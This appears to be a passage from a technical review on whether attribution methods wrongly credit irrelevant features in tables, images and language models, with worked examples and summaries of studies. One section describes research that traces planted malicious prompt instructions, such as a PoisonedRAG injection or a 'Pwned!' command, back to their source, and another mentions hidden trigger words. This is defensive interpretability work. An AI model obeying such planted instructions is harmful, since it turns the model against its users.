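The importance can come from SHAP, as in *Data-driven sparse identification of governing PDEs via knockoff filters and multi-criteria trade-offs* (2026), which uses knockoffs to find equations that fit data. The paper notes that training must not depend on the order of the columns, or the comparison between a feature and its knockoff won't be fair. A tree algorithm that breaks ties in favour of the first column would violate this condition.

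The main difficulty is that knockoffs require the joint distribution of the features, which analysts usually have to estimate. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) points out that if the estimate is wrong, the swapping property no longer holds exactly, and studies when the method still works approximately. The selection also depends on one random draw of the knockoffs, so a new draw can change it.

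Even when knockoffs work as intended, they limit only the average share of false discoveries over repeated data sets. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which applies knockoffs to features inside a neural network, suggests that researchers can report that "at most 10%" of its 129 discoveries are false, but any single list may contain a higher share.

The knockoff method doesn't select features that are exact copies of each other. A valid knockoff of the flats' size has to match the registry size on every row, so it equals the size itself. The same applies to the registry size, so W should be zero for both features apart from random variation in training.

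The generalised covariance measure is a conditional test that needs no synthetic columns. It predicts both the target and feature j from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. Zheng and Raskutti warn that such tests can become unreliable when features are strongly dependent, when they matter mainly in combination, or when either prediction is poor. The two coin tosses from the first section, where the target is whether they differ, are an extreme case of features that matter in combination. The second toss predicts neither the first toss nor the target, so the prediction errors are the original values. These are uncorrelated, so the test misses both tosses.

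### Removing a feature and retraining

González removed the gene column and retrained the model, a test often called leave-one-covariate-out. It shows whether the other features can replace the one removed. It requires a model that can learn from those features and enough held-out rows to detect a small loss in performance. Hooker and Mentch advise removing correlated features together.

For images, researchers remove each picture's highest-scoring pixels, retrain the network on the altered pictures, and measure how far its accuracy falls. This procedure is called ROAR (remove and retrain). The pixels are chosen separately for each picture because objects appear in different positions, so removing the same pixel from every picture is rarely informative. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROAR's surprising original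 result was that many popular attribution methods did no better than random scores.

One explanation is that the pattern of missing pixels reveals the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution*, imagine a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good attribution map highlights the object, so removing the highest-scoring pixels leaves a blank patch where the object was. The retrained network can use the patch's position to tell which side the object was on, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

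Let C be the class, M the pattern of removed pixels and x′ the altered picture. The information that x′ contains about the class is then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test is meant to measure. The second is the information in the pattern alone. The third would offset the second, but falls to zero if the altered picture shows exactly which pixels are missing.

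Rong and colleagues measured this leak on small photographs in ten classes. They trained networks on black-and-white images of the patterns, which contained no pixel values from the photographs. The best reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

To make the gaps harder to see, they fill each one with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels and a little random noise. They tested this by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and once by removing the lowest-scoring first. With a fixed fill colour, the two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.09). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.59. The results were also similar with and without retraining, so they recommend skipping retraining and call this version ROAD, for remove and debias.

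*Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that leakage is impossible if the replacement values are drawn from their distribution given the remaining features. This holds when the same features are removed from every picture, but an attribution map can select different ones for each. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids the problem by choosing which patches to remove without regard to the picture or its class, so the pattern of removed patches can't reveal the class.

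The same problem arises with tables if the analyst removes different features from different rows. Suppose someone blanks out the highest-scoring cell for each loan applicant. If approved applicants mostly lose their income and rejected applicants mostly lose their debts, the position of the empty cell reveals the decision. Dropping a whole column, as González did, avoids this leak because every row loses the same feature.

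Cai and colleagues point out another flaw in removing the highest-scoring features first, which is that it leaves in features with large negative scores. These can also be informative about the class. When they removed 90% of the features in order of absolute Integrated Gradients scores, accuracy fell 6% lower than after random removal, as it should for a useful map. They also suggest keeping the top features and removing the rest. But if the removed features are filled with a fixed colour, the shape of the kept region can reveal the class too, and this time the leak makes the map look better than it is. In Rong and colleagues' experiment, one smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked last of four in the test that removed the highest-scoring features first, but best in the test that removed the lowest-scoring features first.

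### Comparing training rows with held-out rows

A feature that helps only by letting the model memorise training rows should stop helping on new rows, so comparing its importance scores on the two sets can expose it. This comparison works best with scores based on the model's error, because ordinary SHAP values can stay large even when the feature moves predictions in the wrong direction, as Loecher found with the passenger ID.

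For the tree that used lottery numbers, an error-based score would be positive on the training flats, where the lottery splits reduce the mean squared error from 2,500 to zero, and negative on new flats, where they raise it to 5,000.

In Madakkatel and Hyppönen's simulations, the error-based Shapley values of noise features were 1.5 to 4 times smaller on unseen data than on training data, while those of informative features did not shrink in this way. Using this difference to detect irrelevant features requires held-out rows that are independent of the training rows. If one patient's records appear in both sets, the Shapley value of a memorised patient number will not shrink.

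Held-out scores can also supply a null distribution without shuffling. Vita, which Müller and colleagues included in their comparison, treats features with a held-out importance of zero or less as noise. It mirrors their scores around zero to estimate how high noise can score by chance. This takes less than a minute for 5,000 features, but it requires many noise features. In the simulation with 30 relevant features, Vita found 64% of them after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and its false discovery rate was 10%, twice the target.

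### A random control that wasn't random enough

A null control is useful only if it contains no information. In *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, Smytzek and Zeller (2026) found that their control did contain information. They wanted to improve software that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. For each of 310 real bugs, they trained a random forest to distinguish failing from passing test runs, using features such as whether a variable was empty. They weighted each line by the largest importance of any feature linked to it, and used these weights to adjust an existing ranking. The control replaced the learned importances with random numbers.

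The table shows how often a line that the real repair had changed came first, averaged over five ranking formulas.

| Weights | Correct line ranked first |
|---|---|
| None (the existing ranking) | 15.3% |
| Learned importances | 16.1% |
| Random importances | 17.3% |
| Learned importances, shuffled among the features | 14.3% |
| Largest possible weight on the correct lines | 49.4% |

The random numbers did slightly better than the learned importances, but they weren't a pure noise control, because the resulting weights largely reflected how many features each line had. The largest of k random numbers between 0 and 1 averages k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for a line with one feature and 0.9 for a line with nine. The median rank correlation between a line's weight and its number of features was 0.97 for the random weights and 0.38 for the learned ones. Smytzek and Zeller attribute the slight advantage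 of the random weights to this property of the code.

They therefore added a second control, which shuffled the learned importances among the features. This kept the same set of values and the same links between features and lines, and changed only which feature had which importance. The learned importances did slightly better than this control, but the differences among the first four rows were all too small to count under the study's rules.

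The last row is a positive control, which shows whether the method could have detected a real effect. Since perfect information raised the success rate to 49.4%, the poor result for the learned importances wasn't due to the way the study turned them into a ranking. One likely cause is that 72% of the bugs had only one failing test run. Many features could distinguish that run from the others, and which of them the forest used was close to arbitrary.

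### Which tests catch which causes

The table covers the causes of misleading ranks from the earlier sections.

| Cause | Tests that catch it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Shuffling and refitting; a comparison with the feature's own shadow; removal scored on held-out rows; error-based scores on held-out rows | A probe with fewer distinct values; new seeds on the same rows |
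| Suppression | A test of association with the target | Shuffling and refitting; probes; shadows; knockoffs; removal; held-out scores |
| Correlation with a relevant feature | Knockoffs; conditional tests; removal | Shuffling and refitting; all shadow tests; a test of association |
| Correlation among irrelevant features | Shadows from shuffled rows; knockoffs; a test of association | Boruta; shuffling one column |
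| Value function | Changing the feature while the model stays fixed | Shuffling and refitting; shadows; a test of association |
| Salience in images | Comparison with an edge filter, or with a model trained on data where the pattern is uninformative | Rerunning the attribution; a random-weights check that compares signed scores |
| Chance among many features | P-values corrected for the number of features; new data | Uncorrected p-values; averaging over seeds on the same rows |

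The suppressor from the sensor example, x₂, passes almost every test. The model relies on it, so it scores higher than any shadow feature, and removing it lowers the accuracy even after retraining. It works equally well on new rows, and knockoffs should select it too. Only a test of association shows that x₂ is unrelated to the target. Such a test requires enough data, since with 100 rows a correlation has to exceed about 0.2 to be significant at the 5% level.

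The value function causes a different error. In the earlier example with f = x₁ + 0.3x₃, the conditional rule credited x₂, which the model doesn't use. If the target follows f, x₂ is associated with the target and will score higher than its shadow, so these tests correctly identify x₂ as informative. To detect that the model ignores x₂, the analyst has to change its value in the model's input and confirm that the prediction stays the same.

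### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests and use the expensive ones only on features that remain near the top. For a table, a reasonable order is:

1. Check that the model predicts held-out rows better than guessing. If it doesn't, its ranking says little about the data.
2. Recompute the attributions with new random seeds, then compare error-based scores on training and held-out rows. Neither step requires retraining.
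3. Run a shadow test that shuffles whole rows, and correct the p-values for the number of features. In a separate run, plant a weak signal in one column to check that the test can find it.
4. Test the remaining features for association with the target. A feature that fails may be a suppressor or may matter only in combination with others, so look at it alongside the features it works with before discarding it.
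5. Remove the remaining features one at a time and in correlated groups, retraining each time. If there are many features and their joint distribution is well understood, use knockoffs instead.
6. If the ranking is supposed to describe the model, change each top feature while the model stays fixed, and check that its predictions change.
7. Repeat the important findings on new rows. The earlier steps used the existing rows to choose the features, so an ordinary test on the same rows would be too favourable. When new data isn't available, methods for selective inference can correct for the choice. *Selective Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models* (2026) develops one for features chosen by their Shapley share of the reduction in error, assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

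Shuffling a single pixel's values across images means little, so image data needs substitutes for steps 3 to 5. The analyst can compare the attribution map with the output of an edge filter, then train a second model on data where the suspicious pattern is equally common in every class. If the second model's map highlights the pattern just as strongly, the highlighting isn't evidence of a shortcut. The analyst can then run a removal test, filling in the removed regions so that the gaps don't show.

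## Do attributions for language models credit irrelevant words and internal features?

For a language model, a feature can be a token (a word or a piece of one) or a longer block of the prompt, such as a sentence. A feature can also be inside the model, where each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers score the components that produce these activations or the patterns the activations form.

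Showing that a feature is irrelevant is harder in a language model's prompt than in a table. An analyst can shuffle a column of lottery numbers because it holds the same kind of information in every row, but the tenth word of a prompt has no fixed meaning. Deleting a word may leave a sentence that nobody would write. Two passages may also contain the same information, so deleting only one may not change the output even if the model uses that information.

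Language models also learn from vast amounts of text before they are given a particular task, so a benchmark can't guarantee that a model ignores an irrelevant word. *GECOBench* (2024) uses sentences whose male, female and non-binary versions differ only in gendered words such as pronouns, so only those words reveal the version. But BERT, the language model in the benchmark, may have learned earlier that nurses are usually women. If BERT uses the word "nurse" to predict the version, an attribution that credits it describes the model correctly, even though the word is irrelevant in the benchmark's data.

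### Irrelevant sentences in coding prompts

*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FeatureSHAP, which scores blocks of a prompt, each a segment of the instructions or a statement of code. It removes various combinations of blocks, runs the model on what remains, and measures how similar the new output is to the original. This similarity is the value function in the Shapley formula, and the scores add up to 1.

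To test this, the researchers inserted one irrelevant block at a random place in each prompt. Some blocks were nonsense, such as a sentence about zebras navigating caves by sonar. Others were realistic blocks from another prompt in the same benchmark, such as an instruction to implement binary search in a task about text. The researchers kept a prompt only if the model's output stayed exactly the same.

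The table shows the average share of attribution that the inserted block received. Each range covers four models, three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano.

| Inserted block | Task | FeatureSHAP | Scores guessed by GPT-5-mini | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Writing code | 0.010–0.029 | – | 0.161–0.180 |
| Nonsense | Describing code | 0.017–0.049 | – | 0.173–0.194 |
| Realistic | Writing code | 0.009–0.025 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
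| Realistic | Describing code | 0.017–0.035 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

On average, the irrelevant blocks received between 6% and 28% of the equal share that random scores would give each block. FeatureSHAP's median was zero in every setting. The study doesn't report how often an irrelevant block ranked first, but the averages limit how often this could have happened. The prompts had at most about 12 blocks, so the top block must have at least about a twelfth of the total. With an average of 0.010, an irrelevant block could have ranked first in no more than roughly one prompt in eight. With an average of 0.049, it could have done so in up to about three in five.

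These results are encouraging, but the filter makes the test easier. It kept between 54 and 395 prompts per setting, at most about 35% of a benchmark, and excluded every case in which irrelevant text changed the answer. It also guarantees that the inserted block adds nothing when all the other blocks are present. Any credit the block receives must therefore come from prompts with other blocks removed, where an instruction to implement binary search may be the only task left. The honours student's field of study received credit in a similar way, from situations other than her own.

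The paper describes the Shapley calculation as exact but also gives a sampling ratio of zero, so it is unclear how many combinations the program tried. If the program removed only one block at a time, the filter would make a score of zero almost certain.

GPT-5-mini estimated each block's importance from the prompt and output, without running the model under test, yet its average score for the irrelevant block was lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight settings with realistic text. A low score for irrelevant text can therefore come from a good guess about what should matter, much as edge detectors can do well on image benchmarks without using the model. A model with a hidden trigger word would be a better test, because a method that guesses from the text would probably miss the trigger.

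### Planted instructions and duplicate evidence

Other researchers plant text that does affect the output. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) add malicious passages to long prompts and try to trace the output back to them. If a model prints "Pwned!" after reading a planted instruction to do so, that instruction is almost certainly the source. TracLLM found 89% of the passages that an attack called PoisonedRAG had planted in one data set, and it did better overall than older methods, including Shapley values and a version of LIME. Estimating Shapley values accurately requires many random orders, which takes a lot of computation when the prompt is long.

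Relevant passages can also score low when several of them can each produce the same output. Suppose a prompt contains five copies of an instruction and any one of them is enough. Removing one copy changes nothing, so a method that removes one passage at a time gives all five a score of zero. In the Shapley calculation, a copy contributes only when it comes before the other four, so each gets 0.2 instead of the 1 that a single copy would get. An irrelevant passage with a small accidental score can then outrank the copies more easily.

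TracLLM averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. In this example, each copy would score 1. But irrelevant passages also raise the probability of the output by chance in some orders, and averaging only those orders inflates their scores. TracLLM also returns a fixed number of passages, so it includes irrelevant ones whenever fewer than that are relevant.

Users sometimes want the source of a single word in an answer, such as a number, year or name. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces such words to individual tokens in the prompt. The paper reports an 11% to 23% improvement in accuracy over earlier methods on four benchmarks, but this doesn't show how often irrelevant tokens still ranked high.

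When the source is unknown, researchers often use deletion scores instead. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the numbers that represent the highest-ranked tokens with zeros and measures how much the probability of the correct next word falls. A row of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so it may disturb the model in the same way that black pixels disturbed the hand-built colour network.

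Results for one language model may not apply to another. According to *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), earlier work found that average attention weights gave effective attributions for some models but not others.

### Features inside the model

A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of patterns, only a few of which are present at a time:

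x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each pattern dⱼ is a fixed list of numbers, and aⱼ measures how strongly it is present. One common way to train the autoencoder is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|aⱼ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ penalises the use of many patterns at once. The patterns are the "features", and researchers name them by looking at texts that activate them. A feature might respond to praise, for example.

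Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP finds the features that affect a model's behaviour. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features at the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether a film review is positive from the feature values at the review's last token. The probe was right 76% of the time. They then used SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features.

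For the causal test, they changed one feature, converted the result back into activations, and let GPT-2 continue. They measured the change in

score of "wonderful" − score of "awful"

where the scores are the ones GPT-2 gives to possible next words. They applied this to 116 features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its effect was 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural-network probe. SHAP didn't reliably predict the direction of the effect for either probe.

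Three attribution methods agreed much more closely on the neural-network probe, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. This is weak evidence that they are right, because all three explain the probe, which isn't part of GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise a positive review without influencing the words GPT-2 produces.

Averaging over reviews can also give a high rank to a feature that matters in many reviews but is inactive in the one at hand, where removing it does nothing. In 100 sentences, the global SHAP ranking had a correlation of −0.27 with the measured effects, largely because such features ranked high. SHAP values computed for each sentence had a correlation of 0.41. Among active features only, the global ranking did about as well as the per-sentence ranking for the linear probe and better for the neural network.

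### Why inserted words were easier to find

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested the attributions on 100 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by one small edit. In one version of the test, they deleted a sentence's only word that expressed a positive or negative opinion. In the other, they added "it was" and such a word to the end of a neutral sentence. They counted the features whose values changed as relevant and compared them with randomly chosen features.

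| Edit | AUROC, SHAP for the sentence | AUROC, global SHAP | GPT-2's output moved the expected way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word removed | 0.520 | 0.509 | 77% |
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 70% |

A comparison feature outranked a changed feature 48% of the time after a removal, which is almost chance, and 21% of the time after an insertion. The removals clearly affected GPT-2, but Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that each one changes many features by amounts too small to detect.

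The position of the edit may also contribute. The probe reads the features at the end of the sentence, where words were always inserted, but deleted words could have been anywhere in the sentence.

Another reason is that the formula gives a usually inactive feature a score near zero when an edit turns it off. For the linear probe, a feature's score is its weight × (its value − its average). Suppose a feature for praise has a weight of 1 and an average of 0.1. If an inserted word raises it from 0 to 5, it scores 4.9. If deleting a word lowers it from 5 to 0, it scores −0.1 in the edited sentence, although the change is just as large. Dark pixels get small scores against a black baseline for the same reason.

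This can't be the whole explanation, because the global ranking shows the same asymmetry and doesn't depend on the sentence. The global ranking's success with insertions also makes the 0.792 less impressive. Every insertion used the same phrase, so it probably changed many of the same features each time, and a fixed list could identify them without any information about the sentence. Deleting words from the ends of sentences, and computing SHAP before and after the deletion, would help separate these explanations.

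### How many of the features matter?

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* used knockoffs to test an autoencoder's features in the small language model Pythia-70M on 4,096 film reviews. It tested the 512 most active of the autoencoder's 32,768 features and selected 129. The paper concludes that the other 75% of the 512 are noise or spurious.

That conclusion is too strong. Knockoffs can miss a relevant feature if its signal is weak or if other features carry the same information. The paper also treats features that scored lower than their knockoffs as misleading, but an irrelevant feature does this about half the time by chance. The knockoffs also assume normally distributed features, but many of these features are zero for most reviews. The result does show that a feature can be highly active without good evidence that it is related to sentiment.

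### Ranking attention heads

Researchers also rank a model's components, such as its attention heads, which move information between tokens. The reference method, activation patching, replaces one component's activation with its activation on a contrasting prompt and measures how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation:

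estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

Attribution patching works if the output changes linearly with the activation being patched. Suppose the output is a², where a is a component's activation, and patching changes a from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the component's effect as 0.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the two methods on nine combinations of model and task. Attribution patching's top five heads included between 31% and 88% of the true top five, depending on the combination. At 31%, between three and four of the five heads it ranked highest were not in the true top five, although some may have ranked just below fifth. The three lowest figures all came from fact-completion tasks.

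One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names was truly seventh of 144, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the way later layers respond to the change, and added a term for the curvature of that response:

½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. In the a² example, this term equals 1 and corrects the estimate completely. Adding the term moved the GPT-2 head up to 12th. A single correction can overshoot for larger changes, so they also developed a version that works in small steps.

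Attribution patching estimated the effects of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 almost exactly, with a correlation above 0.999 between estimated and measured effects for about 2,500 features in each of two layers. SHAP did far worse in Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, but the tasks differed, and SHAP was explaining a probe, while attribution patching explained the same output that the test measured. The contrast suggests that these features aren't especially hard to score if the method explains the output being tested.

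Using more prompts doesn't necessarily correct the ranking of heads. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. The error that remained after averaging mostly had the same sign. They therefore measured the true effects on a few prompts and used the typical error to correct the averages for other prompts. In larger models, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% on fact completion.

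### A model with a known circuit

Activation patching measures the effect of changing one component, which may differ from the effect of changing several together. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, avoid relying on patching by training a model to perform a task through a known set of connections, called a circuit. The model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

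| Method | AUROC for connections in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of connections, one gradient | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Activation patching of connections | 0.28 |

With activation patching, a connection outside the circuit outranked one inside it 72% of the time, which is surprising because the method measures effects exactly. Mueller and colleagues note that it is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and that it tests each connection alone. On GPT-2, where they judged each circuit by how well it reproduced the model's behaviour, activation patching did best of all the methods. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 over three attempts, which suggests that these figures are fairly imprecise.

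### Which known causes apply to language models?

Some causes of error from tables and images have clear counterparts in these experiments, while others are only plausible.

| Cause | Status in language models | A test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient at one point misses part of the effect | Shown for attention heads | Activation patching of the top-ranked heads |
| Averaging leaves errors that recur | Shown for attribution patching | Exact measurements on a few prompts |
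| Substitutes divide the credit | Follows from the Shapley formula | Varying the number of copies of a planted text |
| Unrealistic inputs distort scores | Likely when methods delete words | Replacing words with plausible alternatives |
| Attributions reflect the input more than the model | Partly shown | Comparing a trained model with a random one |
| A probe memorises accidental patterns | Plausible | Retraining the probe on shuffled labels |
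| Suppressors receive credit | Plausible | Checking each top feature's association with the label |

Some of the evidence that attributions reflect the input comes from networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that attribution methods, probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of such networks, much as a standard analysis of brain scans once found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. In the beer reviews that Zhou and colleagues altered, attention also gave decoy words about as much weight as informative ones, but the networks in that study were much simpler than current language models.

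Suppressors could easily arise in a probe. If several features for praise are stronger in long sentences, a feature that tracks length would help the probe correct for the effect of length, even if long sentences are no more positive than short ones. SHAP would then credit the length feature. None of these experiments checked for such features.
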